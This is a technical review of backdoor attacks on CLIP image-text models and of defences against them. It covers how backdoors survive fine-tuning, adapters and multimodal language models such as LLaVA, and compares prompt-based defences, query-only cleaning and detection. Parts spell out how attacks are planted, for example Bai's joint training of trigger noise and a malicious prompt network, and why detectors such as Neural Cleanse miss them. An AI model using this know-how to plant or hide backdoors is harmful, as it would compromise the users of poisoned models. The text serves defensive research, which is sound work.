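Full fine-tuning is a useful comparison because it can change the encoder's response to the trigger, though the size of the change varied greatly with the data. When Zhang's team trained the poisoned encoder and a linear layer on labelled ImageNet images, the ASR of Liang's BadCLIP fell to 10%. It stayed at 92.5% when they used clean image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions and CLIP's usual loss.

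CleanCLIP repairs a model by training both encoders on clean pairs, combining CLIP's usual loss with losses that use images alone and texts alone. Zhang's team used 250,000 pairs. For the ordinary patch, CleanCLIP left a higher ASR than the linear probe (24% against 3%) but also a higher triggered accuracy (40% against 28%). This is probably because CleanCLIP weakens the trigger's effect on the image vector, whereas the probe leaves that effect alone and only changes which class triggered images are assigned to. Choosing between the two by ASR would therefore favor the probe, even though it makes more errors on triggered images.

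The *BadCLIP++* team tested the persistence of several attacks under further training, always measuring the ASR on zero-shot ImageNet classification afterwards.

| Attack | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.00% | 64.52% | 17.13% | 38.77% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 53.21% | 15.23% | 32.69% |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% |
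| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% |

CleanerCLIP, a later relative of CleanCLIP, nearly eliminates a backdoor that CleanCLIP barely weakens. An attack can therefore be called persistent only against particular kinds of training. The 92.5% for Liang's BadCLIP after ordinary fine-tuning should count as one measurement, not two, because Zhang's paper gives the same figure with the same clean accuracy, 54.5%. The two teams do, however, describe different image encoders.

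Together, the table and the linear-probe results show that the number of trained parameters poorly predicts whether a backdoor survives. The ordinary patch had an ASR of 65% after the user trained the entire model, but only 0.2% after the user trained just a linear layer. Training just a linear layer also reduced BadCLIP++'s ASR more than training the entire model did. Discarding the text encoder weakened the trigger's link with "banana" more than retraining both encoders on clean captions did.

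The team's proof that a small step of clean training leaves the backdoor in place rests on a comparison of two distances. Let m be the distance between the average vector of real banana images and that of other images, and let ε be an upper limit on the distance between the average triggered image and the average banana. Under the theorem's assumptions, if

$$m>\kappa\,\varepsilon\quad\text{then}\quad\langle\nabla L_{\text{clean}},\,\nabla L_{\text{backdoor}}\rangle\ge 0$$

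where κ is at least 1 and measures how unevenly changes in the parameters move the vectors in different directions. The inequality on the right means that a small step that improves the clean task does not, to a first approximation, undo the backdoor. The condition fails when the triggered images lie too far from the real ones, as those of an ordinary patch may well do.

### The DIFE audit

Xiang and colleagues approached the question from the user's side. Their audit, DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), keeps a finished poisoned CLIP fixed and changes only how a system uses it, such as to compare images with class names, train a classifier on the image vectors, or search a collection. They leave a cell blank, rather than entering a zero, when a test doesn't apply, for example when the trigger is a word and the system accepts only images.

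They reproduced five attacks on a CLIP of the same size as Zhang's and ran the main tests on CIFAR-10. The encoder swaps described earlier traced the backdoors from BadEncoder, Liang's BadCLIP and the patch attack with poisoned captions to the image encoder, so all three should work wherever a system reuses that encoder. In classifiers trained on the frozen image vectors, their ASRs were 99.96%, 99.92% and 100%.

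For the patch attack, this is far from the 3% and 0.2% that the other two teams found with linear probes on ImageNet. The number of classes may explain part of the gap. With ten classes, a triggered vector that points only roughly towards airplanes could be assigned to just nine other classes. On ImageNet there are 999 others, and several of them are fruits, like the target class, banana.

The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because *BadCLIP++* also reports linear probes on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 23% for the ordinary patch, 4% for BadEncoder, 8% for Liang's BadCLIP and 48% for BadCLIP++. CIFAR-10 contains dogs but no bananas, so these figures may also reflect a change of target.

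A more likely cause is the way the auditors prepared their encoders. Their poisoned models classify 97% to 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, even without a new classifier. The clean encoder in the *BadCLIP++* tests, which is of a different type, reached only 88% with a linear probe trained for the task. The auditors' high accuracy suggests that they trained on CIFAR-10 itself when they planted the backdoors. Such training would cluster the images of each class tightly around the text vector of its name. An image with a trigger aimed at the word "airplane" would then also land among photographs of airplanes, and a linear probe would classify it as one. The auditors did not test this explanation. If it is right, the near-total survival applies to an attacker who knows the user's task, and Zhang's result is a better guide for tasks the attacker did not foresee.

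The 100% ASR in the same column for Bai's BadCLIP, under reuse of the image vectors, also calls for care, because the attack leaves the encoders clean and its trigger does nothing without the malicious prompt. The auditors probably kept that prompt in place, since the figure matches the score in the attack's own test.

For image-text retrieval, Xiang's team report almost no effect, with a score of 0.0001 for each of the three attacks. This is weak evidence that search systems are safe. In the audit's further retrieval tests on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the trigger is a word added to the query, so an attack that responds to an image patch is not activated. Tests that put the trigger in an image show much larger effects. Zhang's team found a 75% success rate for the triggered image in their collection. *BadCLIP++* reports that, even after CleanCLIP training on COCO, triggered images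 retrieved the target in first place 59% of the time for Liang's BadCLIP and 97% for BadCLIP++.

The auditors also built BadTextTower, an attack on the text encoder in which a nonsense word makes a query about cars behave like one about airplanes. The attack succeeded on 99% of airplane images when the system compared images with text, and on 0.2% when a classifier used only the image vectors. A linear probe removes such a backdoor because it discards the text encoder. A soft prompt like CoOp's keeps the text encoder in use, so the backdoor could still work if users can enter their own text.

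### Frozen encoders inside multimodal language models

A multimodal language model such as LLaVA answers questions about pictures. It passes the output of a CLIP image encoder through a small connecting network, the projector, to a language model that writes the answer. Developers can adapt the system by training only the connecting part. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this with LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers, and with Qwen3-VL, whose connecting parts feed visual information into several layers of the language model.

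A poisoned encoder can carry its backdoor into a vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues fitted one into LLaVA-1.5 and asked for captions, counting a success whenever the caption of a triggered image mentioned the target class. The attack success rate was 95%. Visual prompt tuning lowered it to 81% and CleanCLIP to 23%, but both made ordinary captions worse by a standard measure of overlap with human-written ones. The paper describes no retraining of the projector on the poisoned encoder, so the experiment shows that the backdoor passes through an existing projector. It does not establish whether the backdoor would also pass through a projector newly trained on clean data, though the frozen encoder would give that projector the same altered input.

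Other research from 2026 mostly assumes that the image encoder is clean. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), the attacker controls the fine-tuning of a system with a frozen image encoder and a trainable adapter, as a dishonest fine-tuning service would. The attacker plants the backdoor during fine-tuning, so results from this setup don't show what happens to a backdoor already in the encoder.

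An image can activate a backdoor even when nobody has tampered with the image side of the model. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a multimodal model that gives a malicious answer when a certain word appears in the text. The language model receives words and image content as vectors of the same kind, so an attacker with access to the model's parameters can look for a small change to a picture that makes the encoder and projector produce the trigger word's vector. The prompt contains no trigger, and the encoder is an ordinary frozen copy. A strange response to a picture therefore doesn't prove that the image encoder is poisoned, and replacing the encoder would leave the text backdoor in place.

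### CoOp, adapters and LoRA

No published study appears to have trained an ordinary CoOp prompt, CLIP-Adapter or LoRA update on a CLIP model with a poisoned image encoder and reported the attack success rate. Work on malicious prompts usually assumes clean encoders, as *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does. *Neural Antidote* (2025) trains text prompts on a poisoned CLIP, but to remove the backdoor rather than to adapt the model to a task.

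*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) comes closest to a LoRA test. It studies an encoder backdoor that becomes active when the user fine-tunes the encoder. After full fine-tuning of CLIP, the backdoor's trigger worked on 53% of images on average, with a spread of 21 percentage points. The LoRA experiment used a single configuration of ResNet18, a small image network, and the paper warns against treating the result as evidence about small modules in general.

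Without direct tests, we can only predict the outcome roughly from the scoring formulas. With CoOp, the trigger's push towards the target still has to exceed the correct class's lead, but both now depend on the new text vectors. CoOp keeps the class name in the prompt, so the new vector for "banana" probably still points in roughly the old direction. Training also turns it towards the vectors of real banana images, which is where Liang's BadCLIP puts its triggered images, so that attack should survive well. An ordinary patch depends more on the original text vector, so whether it survives would depend on how far training moves that vector. If the user's task has no banana class, the backdoor can't reach its target, but it may still cause errors.

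CLIP-Adapter mixes the original image vector back in with weight 1 − α, so that share of the trigger's component remains whatever the adapter does. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the text vectors of "dog" and "banana" were (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the trigger moved a dog photograph from (3, 1) to (3, 4). Suppose an adapter ignored the trigger and returned (3, 1) for the triggered photograph. The mixture would be (3, 3.4) at α = 0.2, which still gives "banana", and (3, 2.5) at α = 0.5, which gives "dog". A real adapter is trained without triggered images, so nothing teaches it to ignore the trigger, and the backdoor would probably survive at higher values of α than this example suggests.

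LoRA's effect on a backdoor is harder to predict because LoRA changes the image encoder's computations. In the two closest tests, both on Liang's BadCLIP, the ASR was 98% after visual prompt tuning and 10% after full fine-tuning on labelled images. A LoRA update could plausibly leave an ASR anywhere between these, depending on its rank, the layers it changes and how much labelled data the user has.

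## Can training a small module remove an encoder backdoor?

A small module can suppress an encoder backdoor almost completely if it is trained with a loss designed for that purpose. Plain visual prompt tuning left Liang's BadCLIP with an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%. Two other methods that also train only prompts reduced it to 3% or less. Neither changes the poisoned encoder's parameters, so the protection lasts only while the prompt is in use.

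### Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning

Zhang and colleagues designed Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT) for a user who has a suspicious CLIP model and a few clean, labelled images for one task. The user doesn't know the trigger or the target class and has none of the poisoned data.

CLIP's transformer image encoder divides a picture into patches and passes their vectors through a series of layers, 12 in the version that Zhang's team mainly used. An additional class vector passes through the layers with them and collects information about the whole picture. After the last layer, it becomes the image vector that CLIP compares with text. RVPT adds 50 learned vectors to the input of each of the last nine layers. Training changes only these vectors, which contain about 346,000 numbers, or 0.27% of the model's parameters.

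The training objective has two parts. One is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards the model for classifying the clean images correctly:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here y_i is the correct class of image x_i, and p is the probability from CLIP's usual scoring formula, computed with the prompts in place. The other part, the feature-repelling loss, compares the prompted encoder with the original poisoned one:

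$$L_{\text{FR}}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_i\sum_{d=4}^{12}\cos\big(c_i^{d},\,o_i^{d}\big)$$

where c is the class vector after layer d with the prompts and o is the same vector without them. Training minimises L_CE + 2L_FR, so it turns the vectors away from those of the poisoned encoder as far as correct classification allows.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the poisoned encoder gives a dog photograph the vector (3, 4). The first number helps to identify the dog, and the second records something irrelevant, such as the lighting. If the prompts change nothing, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1. Setting the second number to zero lowers the cosine to 0.6, and reversing its sign lowers it to −0.28. Changing the first number could lower the cosine too, but the cross-entropy loss would rise because the model uses that number to recognise the dog. The combined loss is therefore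 lowest when the prompts keep the features that are useful for the task and drop or reverse the rest.

The trigger never appears in the training images, so neither loss can target it specifically. Zhang's team argue that an encoder with fewer irrelevant features gives a trigger less to act on. As support, they show that RVPT made the deeper layers' vectors change much less when noise, blur, colour changes or the trigger itself were added to an image. This shows that sensitivity and ASR fell together, but not that one caused the other. RVPT also did not help against small disturbances computed specifically to cause errors, with 4.1% of images classified correctly, compared with 4.4% without it.

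### What RVPT achieves, and at what cost

The main test used 16 clean ImageNet images per class. For Liang's BadCLIP, the results were:

| Model | ASR | Triggered accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | – | 55.34% | 62.01% |
| Poisoned CLIP | 99.83% | 0.18% | 61.33% |
| After CleanCLIP | 89.70% | 4.25% | 57.55% |
| With RVPT | 2.76% | 53.90% | 61.81% |

The most convincing result is that, with RVPT, the model classifies triggered images almost as well as clean CLIP does. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.11% or lower for the five other attacks tested. For Liang's BadCLIP, the ASR was 3.4% and 0.6% on two larger image encoders.

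When Zhang's team also added the repelling loss to full fine-tuning, the ASR fell from 10% to 0% with labelled ImageNet images and from 92.5% to 18% with clean image-text pairs. The loss therefore seems to matter more than the choice of module. Training only a prompt has the advantage of needing little data and computing. RVPT took 45 minutes and 16,000 images, while CleanCLIP took almost four hours and 250,000 image-text pairs.

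One image per class was enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) of two simple attacks close to zero. Liang's BadCLIP needed eight images per class for its ASR to fall below 5%, and using more than 32 gave no further improvement. Prompts of only five vectors per layer, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, kept the ASR of every attack below 5%. Clean accuracy was best with 25 to 50 vectors and fell with longer prompts, which Zhang's team attributed to overfitting. Prompts in the later layers worked better than prompts in the early ones, perhaps because useful and useless features are harder to separate in early layers.

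Discarding features that one task doesn't need can reduce accuracy on other images. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. RVPT cut the clean accuracy of the model poisoned with Liang's BadCLIP from 30.8% to 16.8% on ImageNet-A, while CleanCLIP cut it only to 25.5%. The ASR was also higher there, at 12.8%. Zhang's team interpreted the lost accuracy as a sign that RVPT concentrates on features that are predictive on ImageNet. Even if that is right, the user loses almost half of the correct answers on these difficult images. The team did not run plain visual prompt tuning on ImageNet-A, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the repelling term.

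The protection carries over fairly well to other data. The ASR was 6.8% on art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and 1.7% on sketches. Leaving the target class, banana, out of the training images also made little difference, with Liang's BadCLIP reaching 3.4%. When prompts trained on ImageNet were used on everyday objects or pets, three simpler attacks stayed below 3%, but that test did not include Liang's BadCLIP.

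RVPT also protected systems that use CLIP for other purposes. In the LLaVA-1.5 captioning test described earlier, it reduced the ASR from 95% to zero. However, the captions became less like human-written ones, scoring 4.5, compared with 6.2 for the poisoned encoder and 7.7 for a clean one. In the image-search test, the triggered picture no longer reached the first ten results. Its average position was 82% of the way down the ranking, compared with 96% for a clean model, so the trigger probably still had a weak effect.

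### Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning

*Neural Antidote* presents Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), which changes the text vectors and leaves the image vectors unchanged. The method is motivated by a plot of image vectors from a model poisoned with Liang's BadCLIP. The triggered images lie on the target class's side of the decision boundary but at some distance from real images of that class, so better text vectors could move the boundary into the gap between the two groups.

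CBPT learns a separate soft prompt for each class, four vectors long by default. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and vectors of 512 numbers, it trains about two million parameters, six times as many as RVPT.

The user has no triggered images to show the prompts, so CBPT creates a substitute by adding noise to clean ones. For each image x with correct class y, it guesses a backdoor class y′, namely the wrong class that the model currently scores highest. It then takes a real image x⁺ of that class, the one farthest away, and looks for noise δ that moves x towards it. The prompts V learn to resist this noise. The two levels of the optimisation are

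$$\min_{V}\;\lambda_1L_{\text{bn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{align}}$$

$$\text{with}\quad\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x^{+})\big)$$

The inner problem (the second line) finds the strongest substitute within a size limit ρ. The outer problem trains the prompts against it with three losses, where p is the classifier's probability:

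- L_bn = −log p(y|x) − a·log p(y|x+δ\*) rewards the correct class for both the clean and the noisy image, with a weighting the noisy one.
- L_adv = −log(1 − p(y′|x+δ\*)) penalises the guessed backdoor class for the noisy image.
- L_align is the mean squared difference between the two images' class probabilities, multiplied by p(y|x) so that it counts most when the model classifies the clean image confidently and correctly.

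With 16 labelled images per class, CBPT lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven attacks on ImageNet from 85.17% to 0.39%, while average clean accuracy stayed at 58.9%. For Liang's BadCLIP, CBPT lowered the ASR from 98.8% to 0.5%, whereas CleanCLIP left it at 94.4% in the same test. One image per class was enough to suppress this attack. Increasing the number of learned vectors per class from one to 16 lowered the ASR from 3.4% to 0.4% but reduced clean accuracy to 55.8%.

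The CBPT paper tests domain shift by training the prompts on ImageNet and running them on four related datasets. On ImageNet-V2, the attack success rate rose by only 0.12 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for CleanCLIP. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift of the four because its photographs are new but were collected in the same way as the originals.

It is less clear why CBPT works. For a photograph of a dog, the highest-scoring wrong class will usually be another breed and hardly ever "banana", so the noise seldom pushes the image towards the attacker's real target. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *GARD*, where they looked for disturbances that change a poisoned encoder's vectors as much as possible, without using the trigger or the target. Noise over the whole image raised the target's probability by 31 points when the real trigger also covered the image,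 but by only 0.1 points for Liang's BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch. Against the same attack, a patch raised the target's probability by 3.4 points, more than that of any other class, even though the patch was larger than the real trigger and in a different place.

A stand-in thus doesn't have to match the real trigger, but it may have to be of the same general kind. But CBPT uses noise over the whole image and still defeats patch triggers, perhaps because it guides the noise towards images of another class, which Wang's team did not do. The choice of image clearly matters, since CBPT left Liang's BadCLIP at 24.7% when it used the nearest image instead of the farthest. Some of the effect could also come simply from moving the text vector of "banana" away from where the attacker aimed. Training the same prompts on clean images alone would show how much, but the paper's main ablations don't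 include that run.

### Weakening the trigger or working around it

A trigger succeeds when its push towards the target class exceeds the correct class's lead. RVPT shrinks the push, while CBPT leaves it unchanged and moves the text vectors that the classifier measures it against.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the text vectors were (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "banana", and the trigger moved a dog photograph from (3, 1) to (3, 4). Suppose RVPT reduces the trigger's shift from 3 to 0.5. The triggered photograph is then at (3, 1.5), with cosines of 0.89 for "dog" and 0.45 for "banana", so it is classified as "dog". CBPT would leave the triggered photograph at (3, 4) but might change the text vector for "banana" to (−0.6, 0.8). The cosines would then be 0.6 for "dog" and 0.28 for "banana", so the photograph would also be classified as "dog". A photograph of a real banana at (0,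 3) would still be classified correctly, with cosines of 0.8 for "banana" and 0 for "dog".

| | RVPT | CBPT |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the prompts | Later layers of the image encoder | Input of the text encoder, one prompt per class |
| Data in the main test | 16 labelled images per class | 16 labelled images per class |
| Stand-in trigger | None | Noise computed for each image |
| Image encoder in the main test | Transformer (ViT-B/32) | ResNet-50 |
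| ASR of Liang's BadCLIP | 2.76% | 0.54% |
| Triggered image's vector | Close to that of the clean image | Same as in the poisoned encoder |

The two ASRs don't show which method is better, because the encoders differ and neither paper tests the other's method. The main results for CBPT also omit accuracy on triggered images, although its losses train the model to classify the noisy images correctly.

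Working around the trigger may be enough for a user who only needs a classifier with a fixed set of classes, but it doesn't protect a linear probe, an image search or a language model that uses the same image vectors. RVPT can protect these systems because it acts inside the encoder. It doesn't erase the backdoor either, but adds vectors that counteract a response still present in the frozen parameters.

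### When the user can only query the model

Both prompts require access to the model's parameters, because training has to trace errors back through an encoder. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed CLIPGuard for users who can only send images to a CLIP model run by someone else. It trains no module and cleans each image before classification, in four stages:

1. CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the image vector moves. A large movement marks a suspicious area.
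2. A separate segmentation model outlines the objects and patches in those areas.
3. CLIPGuard replaces each outlined region with plausible background. It scores the region by how far the image vector moves and how much the similarity to the model's top text matches drops.
4. It keeps the replacement for regions that score above a threshold and sends the repaired picture to the model.

The user needs the image vector and its similarity to texts, so a service that returns only a class name is not enough. On STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the attack success rate of seven kinds of attack from over 95% to between 1% and 6%. The rate for Liang's BadCLIP fell from 98.2% to 3.3%. The repairs also damaged ordinary images, and clean accuracy fell by three to seven points. Cleaning took about 0.16 seconds per image, or about one second for larger images.

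The paper's results labelled ImageNet are less reliable than its STL-10 results. The test set is Imagenette, ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, yet the undefended model's clean accuracy is only 56% to 62%. Zhang's team measured 68% on all 1,000 classes with a poisoned encoder of the same type. One pair of baseline figures also matches, to two decimal places, a pair that *Neural Antidote* reports for a different encoder on the full ImageNet.

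A method that repairs individual regions should also have trouble with a trigger spread over the whole image. The blended pattern did leave the highest ASR on STL-10, but it was only 6.2%. The paper does not explain how replacing a few regions removes the pattern.

### Attackers who expect the defence

None of these three methods has been tested against a backdoor designed to evade it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* concludes that existing defences are mostly heuristic and often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

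CBPT is vulnerable because it relies on a gap between triggered images and real images of the target class. BadCLIP++ is already designed to close this gap by packing triggered images into a tight cluster near real images of bananas. If the two groups overlapped completely, any text vector that rejected the triggered images would also reject bananas. RVPT would have a similar problem if a trigger produced only the features that identify bananas, because a task that includes bananas needs those features and the repelling loss would have nothing to discard. Liang's BadCLIP partly does this, and it was the attack that RVPT suppressed least. *BadCLIP++* reports tests of 19 defences, none of which was prompt tuning. The main tests of RVPT and CBPT don't include BadEncoder.

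An attacker can also poison a model for users who will train their own visual prompts, as *BadBone* (2026) does with an image model. The backdoor still worked after the user tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean data with the help of a teacher model. *BadBone* used ordinary image classifiers and did not test prompts trained with a repelling loss. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that needs no external trigger pattern. Zhang's team acknowledge that RVPT may not stop attacks of this kind. None of the five defences tested against the Concept Confusion attack uses prompt tuning. A backdoor in the prompt itself, which *CLIP-Inspector* looks for, is a separate problem.

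### Reusing the encoder without the prompt

Removing either protective prompt restores the poisoned model exactly, because the encoders never changed. Anyone who copies only the encoder and trains a linear probe on it would get the backdoor back. With CBPT, a class added later has no trained prompt of its own, so its text vector is unprotected. Plain visual prompt tuning leaves the backdoor active, so continuing to train RVPT's prompts without the repelling loss might gradually reactivate it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

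A user who wants to pass on a safe encoder has to change its parameters. Wang and colleagues add noise and patches to clean images, then train the encoder to give the altered images their original vectors. With 20,000 ImageNet images, their method reduced the ASR of six attacks, including BadEncoder and Liang's BadCLIP, to below 1% on both encoders they tested. They did not compare it with RVPT or CBPT.

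### What this means for an owner's watermark

RVPT would probably suppress an encoder owner's backdoor watermark along with any malicious backdoor, and CBPT would do the same for a classifier. Someone using a stolen model could also run CLIPGuard to clean the owner's test images before they reach the model.

A watermark can still be detectable at a low ASR, because its owner only needs the trigger to work more often than chance, while an attacker needs it to work most of the time. At RVPT's 2.76%, about 28 of 1,000 triggered images would still get the answer "banana". If an unrelated model gave that answer for one in 1,000, the difference would be overwhelming evidence of the watermark. At CBPT's 0.54%, the owner would expect 54 hits among 10,000 images instead of 10, also far beyond chance. The simple patch would be undetectable under RVPT, where its ASR is 0.05%.

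This calculation depends on how often an unrelated model labels the same triggered images "banana". For Liang's BadCLIP, the rate could be well above one in 1,000, because the attacker chooses a pattern that clean CLIP already associates with bananas. Neither defence paper reports this rate, so the remaining few per cent could be a trace of the watermark or the natural effect of the pattern.

The owner has a better chance of detecting the watermark with access to the model's files. Both prompt methods leave the encoder unchanged, so an examiner could remove the prompt and test the watermark at full strength. This isn't possible after full fine-tuning, because it changes the encoder's own weights.

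No published study appears to have measured whether a backdoor watermark in CLIP survives RVPT, CBPT or CLIPGuard. The closest result is from *BadCLIP++*, which tested watermark detection at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. With 0.3% of the training pairs poisoned, the test detected the watermark 98.5% of the time before CleanCLIP and 97.1% afterwards. With 0.2% poisoned, detection fell from 90.3% to 82.3%. CleanCLIP also left Liang's BadCLIP almost intact, so surviving CleanCLIP is weak evidence that the same watermark would survive a repelling loss.

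## Can a backdoor be planted in the prompt, and can it be detected?

An attacker who trains the prompt can plant a backdoor in a CLIP classifier without changing either encoder. In published tests, such a backdoor works on nearly every image that contains the trigger. Inspecting the encoders won't reveal the backdoor, because they are the unmodified public ones. An auditor who has the finished model's parameters can find most of these backdoors by searching for a trigger that activates them.

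### How Bai's BadCLIP works

With CoOp, the class descriptions are the same for every image, so a trigger can affect only the image vector. Bai and colleagues instead built their attack on CoCoOp-style prompts, which a small network computes from the image. A trigger therefore changes both the image vector and the vectors of the class descriptions.

The small network h has two layers. It takes the image vector f(x) from the frozen encoder and produces four vectors, which take the place of the words around each class name. If c_i is the name of class i, the probability of that class is

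$$p_\theta(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(h_\theta(f(x)),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(h_\theta(f(x)),c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

This is CLIP's usual formula, except that the text vectors now depend on the image too. The trigger is faint noise δ, the same for every image. The attacker trains the noise and the network's parameters θ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\operatorname*{mean}_i\big[-\log p_\theta(t\mid x_i+\delta)\big]+\operatorname*{mean}_i\big[-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4$$

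The first term rewards the target class t for images with the noise, and the second rewards the correct class for clean images. The limit on δ keeps any colour value from changing by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people don't notice.

The attacker first trains only the noise for three passes over the data, keeping the network at its random starting parameters, and then trains both together for ten passes. Compared with joint training from the start, this warm-up raised clean accuracy by about two percentage points and barely affected the attack success rate (ASR).

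A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a very small change to the image can change the classifier's answer. The text vectors of "dog" and "banana" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a photograph of a dog has the image vector (3, 1). The noise moves the image vector to (3, 1.4). With the original text vectors, the cosines would be 0.91 for "dog" and 0.42 for "banana", so the answer would still be "dog". But the malicious network responds to the shift by turning the text vector of "banana" to (0.8, 0.6). This raises its cosine with the image to 0.98, and the answer becomes "banana". Without the noise, the network does not change the text vectors, and the classifier works normally.

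### Data and results

The attacker needs full access to CLIP's parameters, which are public, and a few labelled images. The main tests used 16 images per class. With one image per class, the attack success rate was 88% on everyday objects, 98% on car models and 95% on human actions. With four, it was above 98% on all three.

BadEncoder needs far more data than the attack by Bai and colleagues because it retrains the image encoder. When they cut BadEncoder's additional images on STL10 from 50,000 to 1,000, its attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 17%. Their attack reached 98.6% with only 16 labelled images per class.

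A customer would see little wrong with the delivered prompt. The table gives average clean accuracy for three kinds of prompt, followed by the ASR of the malicious one. The first two rows cover 11 datasets, and half of each dataset's classes were used in training. For the last row, the attacker trained on ImageNet and tested on the ten other datasets.

| Test | Hand-written prompt | CoCoOp | Bai's BadCLIP | ASR |
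|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes seen in training | 69.3% | 80.5% | 79.6% | 99.5% |
| Unseen classes | 74.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 99.0% |
| Other datasets | 65.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 99.98% |

Accuracy fell most on unseen pet breeds, where the model classified 84% of clean images correctly with the malicious prompt, compared with 98% with CoCoOp. On four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other renditions, the average ASR was 99.9%. *CLIP-Inspector* reproduced the attack on ten of the datasets and got similar average ASRs, 99.0% on seen classes and 96.7% on unseen ones.

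The attack works on unseen classes and other datasets only if the list of possible answers includes the target class, which the attacker chose during training. For example, the ASR of 100% on food photographs means that triggered pictures of food were assigned to an ImageNet class, which a customer building a food classifier would have no reason to list. The attacker therefore needs to guess one class that the customer will use, but doesn't need to know the customer's whole task.

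The backdoor generalises because the prompt varies with the image. When Bai and colleagues repeated the attack with a fixed prompt like CoOp's, the ASR was 95.3% on seen classes but only 2.2% on unseen ones. A likely reason is that training placed the triggered images closer to the target than to the other classes in the training set, but did not account for classes outside it. With an image-dependent prompt, the target's text vector also moves closer to the triggered image, so it matters less which classes compete with the target. A customer who insists on a fixed prompt would therefore limit the attack to classes the attacker had trained on, but would not prevent it.

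### What carries the backdoor

In the component test described earlier, Xiang and colleagues found an ASR of 100% when both the malicious prompt and the trigger were present, and the baseline of about 10% when either was missing.

Measurements of the vectors agree with this result. Bai and colleagues separately varied whether the image encoder and the prompt network received clean or triggered images. On average, the image vector was closest to the target's text vector when both received the trigger. The triggered images' vectors also stayed grouped by true class, whereas backdoors in ordinary image classifiers usually gather triggered images into one cluster. *CLIP-Inspector* found such a cluster in the prompt vectors instead. The prompt vectors that the malicious network computed from triggered images were nearly all alike, although the image vectors of clean and triggered images largely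 overlapped. The network thus amplifies a small shift in the image vector into a large change in the text vectors.

Xiang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% for systems that reuse the image vectors, but they probably kept the malicious prompt in place for that figure, so it is poor evidence that the backdoor still works once the prompt is removed. For ordinary zero-shot classification, they report a rate of only 9.7%.

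The backdoor also depends on the prompt in image search. Bai and colleagues found that 98.3% of triggered images retrieved the attacker's target as the first result when the malicious prompt network was in place. In the audit's standard retrieval test, the figure was 0.1%.

### Is the trigger an ordinary adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make an unmodified model err. Bai's trigger is similar because the attacker computes it by tracing errors back through a frozen encoder to the pixels, and during the warm-up the prompt network has not yet learned anything malicious. If such noise could force the target class on any CLIP classifier, calling the attack a backdoor would be misleading.

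The component test counts against this, because the noise didn't raise the target rate when the prompt was clean. The test doesn't rule out other damage, since the audit doesn't report triggered accuracy.

Noise computed specifically for a clean model is a fairer comparison, and *CLIP-Inspector* provides one for Caltech101, the set of everyday objects. It searched for noise that would push images into a chosen class, with the same limit of 4 on each colour value. On a clean prompt-tuned model, the noise worked on 7.5% of images for the class targeted in the backdoored models, and on 34% for the easiest class. On a model with Bai's backdoor, it worked on 95% of images for the target class and at most 28% for any other class.

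Ordinary perturbations therefore exist in clean models too, but they are much weaker after the same search of about 32 steps. A longer search might narrow the gap. The fixed-prompt version of the attack also suggests that perturbation accounts for part of the effect. Its text vectors can't respond to the trigger, so the noise can work only by moving the image vector towards text vectors that the attacker trained along with the noise. In the image-dependent version, the prompt network produces most of the effect.

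### Why other detectors miss it

Many methods for finding backdoors in CLIP examine the encoder, for example by looking for images that it maps to suspiciously similar vectors. Here the encoder is identical to the public one, so these methods get the same result for a clean and a backdoored model.

Screening the pretraining data also fails, because that data is clean and the attacker adds the trigger later, while training the prompt. Even the customer's own training images can be clean, since a dishonest provider can add the trigger noise to them during training and deliver only the finished prompt.

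Some detectors examine the whole classifier but look for the wrong kind of trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to that class, and it treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. The trigger used by Bai and colleagues is weak noise over the whole image, which a search for small patches won't reproduce. In their test on Caltech101, the malicious model stayed below Neural Cleanse's alarm threshold, as clean CLIP did.

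They tried several other defences on the same dataset:

- Pruning the neurons most sensitive to changes in the input removed the backdoor only at settings that also greatly reduced clean accuracy.
- CleanCLIP lowered the ASR from 99% to 88%, and fine-tuning left it at 99%.
- TeCo, which checks how predictions change when an image is corrupted, separated triggered from clean images only slightly better than guessing.

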